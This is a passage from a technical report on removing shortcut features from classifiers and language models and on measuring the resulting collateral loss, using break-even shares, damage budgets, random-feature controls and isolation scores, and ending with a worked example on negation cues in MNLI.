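| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Removing the feature made performance almost independent of the setting, as intended. Accuracy fell only slightly for occupations, because a biography usually contains enough other evidence. It fell much more in mathematics, where these models are poor at judging solutions and the user's opinion was most of the evidence they could use. If users' opinions are usually right, as in the matched test, removing them loses most of the model's accuracy.

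On the mathematics task, the weights based on the model's probabilities unexpectedly gave fine-tuned models an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for models fine-tuned in the same way on balanced data. Matton and colleagues suggest that the model assigns a higher probability to a text when the opinion fits the solution, so the weights contain some information about the label. If so, the learned link between opinion and correctness helped even though the method ignored the user's actual opinion.

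### When the cue to the context is a shortcut

A method that recognises the context relies on some cue, and that cue can be unreliable too. A moderation model might learn that friendly phrases and rainbow emoji indicate a support forum, where "gay" is harmless. Someone could then add an emoji to get abuse past the model, which would make the emoji a new shortcut under this report's definition.

The coloured digits show how reliable the cue to the context has to be. If a model recognises the context correctly in a share c of cases and follows or reverses the colour accordingly, its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8c. This exceeds the invariant rule's 75% only if c is above 81.25%. For the plain colour rule, the same threshold applied to the share of contexts in which colour agrees with the label. Recognising the context therefore improves on the plain colour rule only if the cue is right more often than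 the original shortcut holds.

A model can do better by taking its uncertainty into account. If it assigns equal probability to the two settings, the evidence from the colour cancels out and it should follow the shape. If its confidence is accurate, it would on average do at least as well as the invariant rule. But a cue can make the model confident and wrong, as the emoji would. Training data can reveal this problem only if they include settings where the cue fails.

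When the model has no cue, in-context risk minimization falls back on pooled training, which uses the shortcut, whereas Stable Feature Boosting starts from the stable predictor. A developer who expects deliberate attacks would prefer the stable predictor as the default.

Some cues are harder to manipulate. A platform knows which forum a comment appears on, and the writer cannot change that by choosing different words. But even this cue can stop working if outsiders start a campaign of abuse against a support forum, because "gay" becomes a sign of abuse there while the forum's name stays the same.

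## How to specify and measure collateral loss

A developer deciding whether to remove a shortcut needs to know how much accuracy the edit gains where the shortcut misleads and how much it loses elsewhere. Researchers measure that loss in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues use the expected unintended movement of the activations, Duan counts the later features that change, and Siu and colleagues add up the changes in scores on benchmarks the edit did not target. None of these measures separates accuracy lost because the feature was useful from accuracy lost because the editing tool was imprecise.

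### A definition by context

The following definition is a synthesis, not an established standard. Let a context be a set of inputs in which the feature has the same relation to the right answer, such as harmless comments that mention gay people. For each context c, calculate

Δ(c) = average loss of the edited model − average loss of the original model

If the loss is the error rate, Δ(c) = 0.1 means ten more errors per 100 inputs. What the change means depends on the context:

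| Context | Example for the word "gay" | What Δ(c) measures |
|---|---|---|
| The feature misleads | "I am a gay man" | Target effect (a fall in loss) |
| The feature is valid | "I hate all gay people" | Collateral loss |
| The task does not involve the feature | "I hate all cocktails" | Collateral loss |

Collateral loss on unrelated tasks is best reported separately from loss where the removed feature was a valid predictor. A perfect edit would not affect unrelated tasks, so any loss there comes from flaws in the editing tool. But even a perfect edit can lower accuracy where the feature was valid, because it removes part of the evidence.

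Developers have to sort examples by the right answer and the feature, not by the original model's mistakes. Suppose an edit only flips 10% of a model's yes-or-no answers at random. Accuracy rises from 0% to 10% on the examples the model used to get wrong, and falls from 100% to 90% on the rest. A developer who had sorted the examples by the model's mistakes would see a target effect, even though the flips were unrelated to any shortcut.

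The measured collateral loss also depends on the choice of loss function. When a classifier of coloured digits can no longer use colour, its confidence drops, which a loss based on probabilities would capture but the error rate would not.

### Who sorts the contexts

People who know the task have to do the sorting, preferably before they see what the edit does. For normative questions, the developer also has to choose whose values to apply.

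In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) make that choice explicit. They built three datasets, on detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. For each, they wrote a causal model, a set of equations that define how concepts such as race or experience influence one another and the label. A language model then turned the values into text. To change a concept, they gave it a new value, recalculated everything it influences while keeping the random noise the same, and had the language model write the text again.

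Models fine-tuned on these datasets tracked the effects in the equations. GPT-4o responded very little to changes in demographic concepts, probably because of its post-training. This was too little by the standard of the equations, but an employer who is not allowed to consider race might regard it as correct.

When people disagree about a context, the developer can keep the disputed cases separate and calculate the result under each view. In an invented example, 1,000 posts contain slurs. Everyone considers 200 harmless and 600 abusive, and people disagree about the other 200. An edit corrects 40 errors on the harmless posts and causes 30 on the abusive ones, for a net gain of 10. It also changes the label on 30 disputed posts from abusive to harmless. If those 30 posts are harmless, the net gain is 40, and if they are abusive, there is a net loss of 20. Because the two views give opposite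 results, the developer has to decide whose judgment to follow. If both results were positive, the developer could make the edit without settling the dispute.

### The break-even share

Khani and Liang report accuracy by context for their artificial digit task, Double-MNIST. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network has to name the one on the left. As the shortcut, the network also receives the label of the digit on the right, which matches the left one about 90% of the time. They trained on 1,000 labelled images and averaged over 50 runs:

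| Model | Digits match (shortcut valid) | Digits differ (shortcut misleads) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 96.6% | 53.4% | 92.7% |
| Without it | 94.8% | 64.1% | 92.1% |
| Without it, after self-training | 96.2% | 56.7% | 92.7% |

Removing the shortcut gains 10.7 points where it misleads and costs 1.8 points where it is valid. By the formula L/(L + G), removal pays only if misleading cases exceed 1.8/(1.8 + 10.7), or about 14%. At the dataset's 10%, the net effect is

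0.1 × 10.7 − 0.9 × 1.8 = −0.55

which is a loss of about half a point. The threshold is fairly insensitive to small errors in these figures. With a cost of 1.9 and a gain of 10.0 it would be 16%, and with a cost of 1.7 and a gain of 11.4 it would be 13%.

The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays fixed as the groups' shares change. This assumption is reasonable when a finished model is used on a different mix of otherwise similar inputs. It fails if the misleading cases in the new setting are harder than those in the test, or if the developer retrains the model on the new mix, because a model that sees more mismatched digits in training will probably rely less on the shortcut. The gap between the two models also shrinks with more training data, so a threshold calculated for one model cannot be applied to another.

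If an error in a misleading case does w times as much harm as one in a valid case, the threshold becomes L/(L + wG). With w = 2, it drops to about 8%, so removal is worthwhile for the dataset, where 10% of cases are misleading.

The last row of the table shows that the edit with the least collateral loss is not always the best one. Compared with plain removal, self-training reduces the collateral loss from 1.8 points to 0.4, but it also reduces the gain on misleading cases from 10.7 points to 3.3. On these figures, keeping the shortcut gives the highest accuracy when misleading cases make up less than about 11% of use. Self-training is best between about 11% and 16%, and plain removal is best above that.

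### Comparing edits at equal damage

Two erasure methods are hard to compare when one removes more of the concept but also does more damage. Avitan and colleagues solve this by limiting the damage. In the MANCE experiments, they allowed each method to lower accuracy on a control concept by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. The control was profession when they erased gender, helpfulness when they erased safety, and answer preference when they erased sycophancy. Within each limit, they picked the step of the method that left the least of the target concept. They measured what was left, called leakage, as the gap between the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

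Some methods had no step within the budget in some of the 39 language-model settings, so Avitan and colleagues also report coverage, the number of settings in which a method stayed within the budget. Average leakage can be misleading without coverage. One version of their method, which could edit in any direction, had an average leakage of 5.7 points under the 1-point budget and 9.8 points under the 3-point budget. A looser budget should not make erasure worse in any given setting, but the average rose because coverage increased from 20 to 30 settings and the additional ones were harder.

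A budget covers only the control concepts someone thought to list. It also limits an average, so a 1-point loss of accuracy on profession could be a 10-point loss for a tenth of the biographies. Avitan and colleagues appear to choose each step using the same test data they report results on, which favours methods with many steps to choose from.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the steering settings on one set of questions and tested them, unchanged, on another. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour and direction, Raj tried several strengths and kept the one that had the largest effect while lowering scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 points.

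The changes in behaviour carried over well to new data, but the damage there often exceeded the budget. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point budget both changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on new questions, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point budget and 76.8% under the 5-point budget.

Part of the problem may be that the tests are too small. Raj requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, not just the measured change, to stay within the budget. Suppose an edit turns 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right. The measured change is zero, but with 1,500 questions the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points. The edit would fail a 1-point budget even though it does no net damage, so a strict budget requires a large test set.

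Raj also found that settings within the budget could still damage abilities the three benchmarks don't cover. This finding came from additional tests on school mathematics problems and predicting Wikipedia text.

### Random-feature controls

A large enough change to a representation, in any direction, can disrupt a model. Researchers repeat the edit with random features or directions to separate this general disruption from the effect of removing a particular feature.

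Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that detect grammatical errors. They tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. They switched off the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, then did the same with an equal number of random features.

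In GPT-2, switching off the selected features raised the log-likelihood of sentences with subject-verb agreement errors by 0.26 on average. It also raised the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentences by 0.23, so most of the effect was not specific to errors. Switching off random features lowered the log-likelihood of the sentences with errors by 0.02, so a comparison with random features alone would have suggested that the selected features detect errors.

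Hardy and Padó set three conditions. Switching off the features must raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than the random control does, leave grammatical sentences nearly unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The first condition was usually met across 13 grammatical phenomena, but all three held with statistical significance for only one phenomenon in one model.

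Using the same number of random features doesn't guarantee an edit of the same size, since some features are more active than others. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) matched the size of the edit instead. They suppressed three features in Qwen3 1.7B related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Some recipes and instructions for changing a tyre kept their layout, but meaningless codes replaced parts of the content. A strict check found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the representation about equally.

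Suppressing any one of the three features at the same strength left the recipes and instructions intact, so testing features one at a time would have missed the damage. Suppressing the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary, to 0.65 of its normal level, compared with 0.56 for the three features together.

Random controls help explain where damage comes from, but a developer should not subtract the random damage from the total, because users experience all of it. The controls also cannot show whether an effect specific to the feature is the target effect or a collateral loss. If erasing negation does more harm than a random edit, the model may have needed negation to find the right answer.

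### Containment and stability

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measure how much other information an eraser removes along with the concept. They use the model's own next-word probabilities, so they don't need to train a separate classifier. An eraser splits each representation H into a part it removes and a part it keeps. If X is the next word and C is the concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, then

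containment = 1 − I_q(X; removed part | C) / I(X; H | C)

stability = I_q(X; kept part | C) / I(X; H | C)

I(X; H | C) is the information the representation gives about the next word once the concept's value is known. High containment means the removed part holds little information besides the concept. High stability means the kept part still holds nearly all the other information. An ideal eraser scores 1 on both.

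The subscript q means that Guerner and colleagues treat the removed and kept parts as independent, combining the removed part of one text with the kept part of another. Suppose a language had the verb forms "goes" and "walk" but not "go" or "walks". Knowing which verb comes next would then reveal whether it is singular or plural. By an ordinary measure, an eraser could hide the number only by also hiding the choice of verb. Combining parts from different texts removes this correlation, so an eraser that removes only the number gets the full score.

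LEACE averaged 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability across several concepts and models. A single removed direction therefore held a fair amount of other information. For singular and plural verbs in English, stability was about 1, so the damage was minimal.

An eraser that does very little can also score well on containment and stability. On grammatical gender in a small French model, LEACE scored 0.93 for containment and 0.95 for stability but erased only 57% of the gender information. Guerner and colleagues therefore report erasure alongside the other two scores.

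Containment and stability also don't measure how useful the concept itself is, because both hold C fixed. An eraser that removed only negation could have a stability of 1 and still make a model fail on "The differential will not grow". We can therefore use these scores to test premise 4, that the edit removes nothing else, but not premise 3, that the remaining features suffice.

### Cause and isolation scores

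Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, they replace part of Llama 2 7B's representation of Paris with the corresponding part from Tokyo. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The scores are:

Cause = share of answers about the target attribute that change to the new value

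Iso = share of answers about other attributes that stay the same, averaged over the attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The best method, which Huang and colleagues trained for both goals at once, had a Disentangle score of 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts. A sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% and 46.8%.

An edit that changes nothing would have a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of about 1, so its average would be about 50%, slightly better than the sparse autoencoder's. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a precise edit from one that has no effect. Huang and colleagues also plot the two scores separately. Replacing a larger part of the representation generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same pair of scores to compare sparse autoencoders.

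None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language. Whether this counts as damage is debatable, because if Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so the edit may reasonably change the language too. Isolation scores depend on which attributes people decide should stay the same, just as collateral loss depends on how people sort the contexts.

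### The deployed model and a refitted one

After an edit, an evaluator can test the model with its other parts frozen, or train a new classifier on the edited representations. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) does both for image models meant to forget certain classes. Some forgetting methods change only the final classifier and leave the other layers frozen. The underlying features stay the same, so a newly trained classifier recognises the "forgotten" classes as well as before, which a test of the deployed model alone would not reveal.

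Refitting a classifier can also hide damage, because it compensates for a linear edit's distortions as long as no information is lost. The later layers of a steered language model are not refitted, so users see any errors those layers make on the edited input. The frozen score, measured without refitting, is therefore the right measure of collateral loss in use. The refitted score shows whether further training could repair the loss or bring the concept back.

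### Strength and the worst context

The strength of an edit can change its effect completely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that too little steering does nothing and too much can degrade performance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a less obvious pattern in a feature with the label "AI self-disclaimer". They asked Qwen3 1.7B questions such as "Are you sentient?" and varied the strength:

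| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard check flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Disclaimers become rarer at both −1000 and +1000. Someone who tested only −1000 would conclude that the model needs the feature to produce disclaimers, and someone who tested only +1000 would conclude that the feature prevents them. At +500, the model instead describes itself as deep in contemplation.

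The standard check flags very short answers and repeated words or characters. It flagged none of the 96 answers with steering at +500, but only 12 of them had a normal variety of words and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Even a full curve can therefore be misleading if its measure of damage misses such failures.

Averages can also hide the contexts where an edit or a shortcut does the most harm. Raj's budget uses the benchmark with the lowest confidence bound, so a gain on one benchmark can't offset a loss on another. Khani and Liang's worst-case test sets the shortcut to the worst value for each image. On Double-MNIST, this lowers the accuracy of the model with the shortcut from 92.7% to 47.3%, while the model without the shortcut stays at 92.1%.

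A worst-context score does not account for how common the context is. On Double-MNIST, it always favours removal, because removal raises accuracy on mismatched digits from 53.4% to 64.1%, even though overall accuracy falls. The score is also biased downwards when the groups are small. If a model is 80% accurate in each of 16 groups and the test has 100 examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 73%. The score also covers only the contexts that someone has listed, although a search such as OODSelect can suggest others.

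### A checklist for negation cues

A small change in a model's representations can accompany a large change in its behaviour. Suppose a developer finds that a model fine-tuned on MNLI treats negation words as a sign of contradiction, and considers using LEACE to erase negation from one layer. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar edit to layer 6 of BERT-base. The edit brought sentences that differ in negation closer together by only 3%, but accuracy on one test fell from 59% to 45.7%.

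The sorting is less simple than it looks, because a negation word can point to the wrong label and still be necessary for the right one:

| Right answer | "Not" decides the answer | "Not" makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The differential will not grow" | The woman angrily remarks that something will not work |
| Entailment or neutral | "The dog is awake" entails "The dog is not asleep" | A pair with "and green is not red" added |

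In the pair about the dog, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction gives the wrong answer, but so does ignoring it. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before editing, have at least two people replace each "not" with another word that fits and label the result. Keep the pairs they disagree about separate.
2. Estimate how often each kind of pair will occur in use.
3. Set a damage budget, choose the layer on half of the pairs, and test the fixed edit on the other half. If the edit has an adjustable strength, record the whole curve before choosing.
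4. Repeat the test with a random edit that moves the representations equally far.
5. Score the deployed classifier, then retrain its last layer and score it again.
6. Report every context, the lowest accuracy, the net change and the break-even share.

The test sets in the next table exist or can be made from existing ones, but all the figures are invented. The pairs with an added statement follow Yuan and colleagues' design, and HANS serves as a test of grammar outside the expected use.

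| Test set | Share of use | Before | Negation erased | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI contradictions that depend on "not" | 10% | 90% | 72% | 89% |
| MNLI contradictions with an unnecessary "not" | 5% | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| Other MNLI pairs that depend on "not" | 3% | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| MNLI pairs with "and green is not red" added | 2% | 55% | 80% | 55% |
| MNLI pairs without negation | 80% | 88% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
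| HANS | none | 55% | 54% | 54% |

The edit raises accuracy by 25 points on pairs with an added statement, but lowers it by 10 points on the other kind of pair where the cue misleads, those that depend on "not". The average gain over both kinds is only 4 points. The random edit also causes the small losses on HANS and on pairs without negation, so these probably come from general disruption. It does not cause the 18-point loss on contradictions that depend on "not".

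The edit lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points when each context is weighted by its share of use, although the lowest accuracy in any of these contexts rises from 55% to 60%. Pairs with an irrelevant negation make up 2% of use. The edit would raise overall accuracy only if they made up more than about 10% and the other contexts kept their relative shares.
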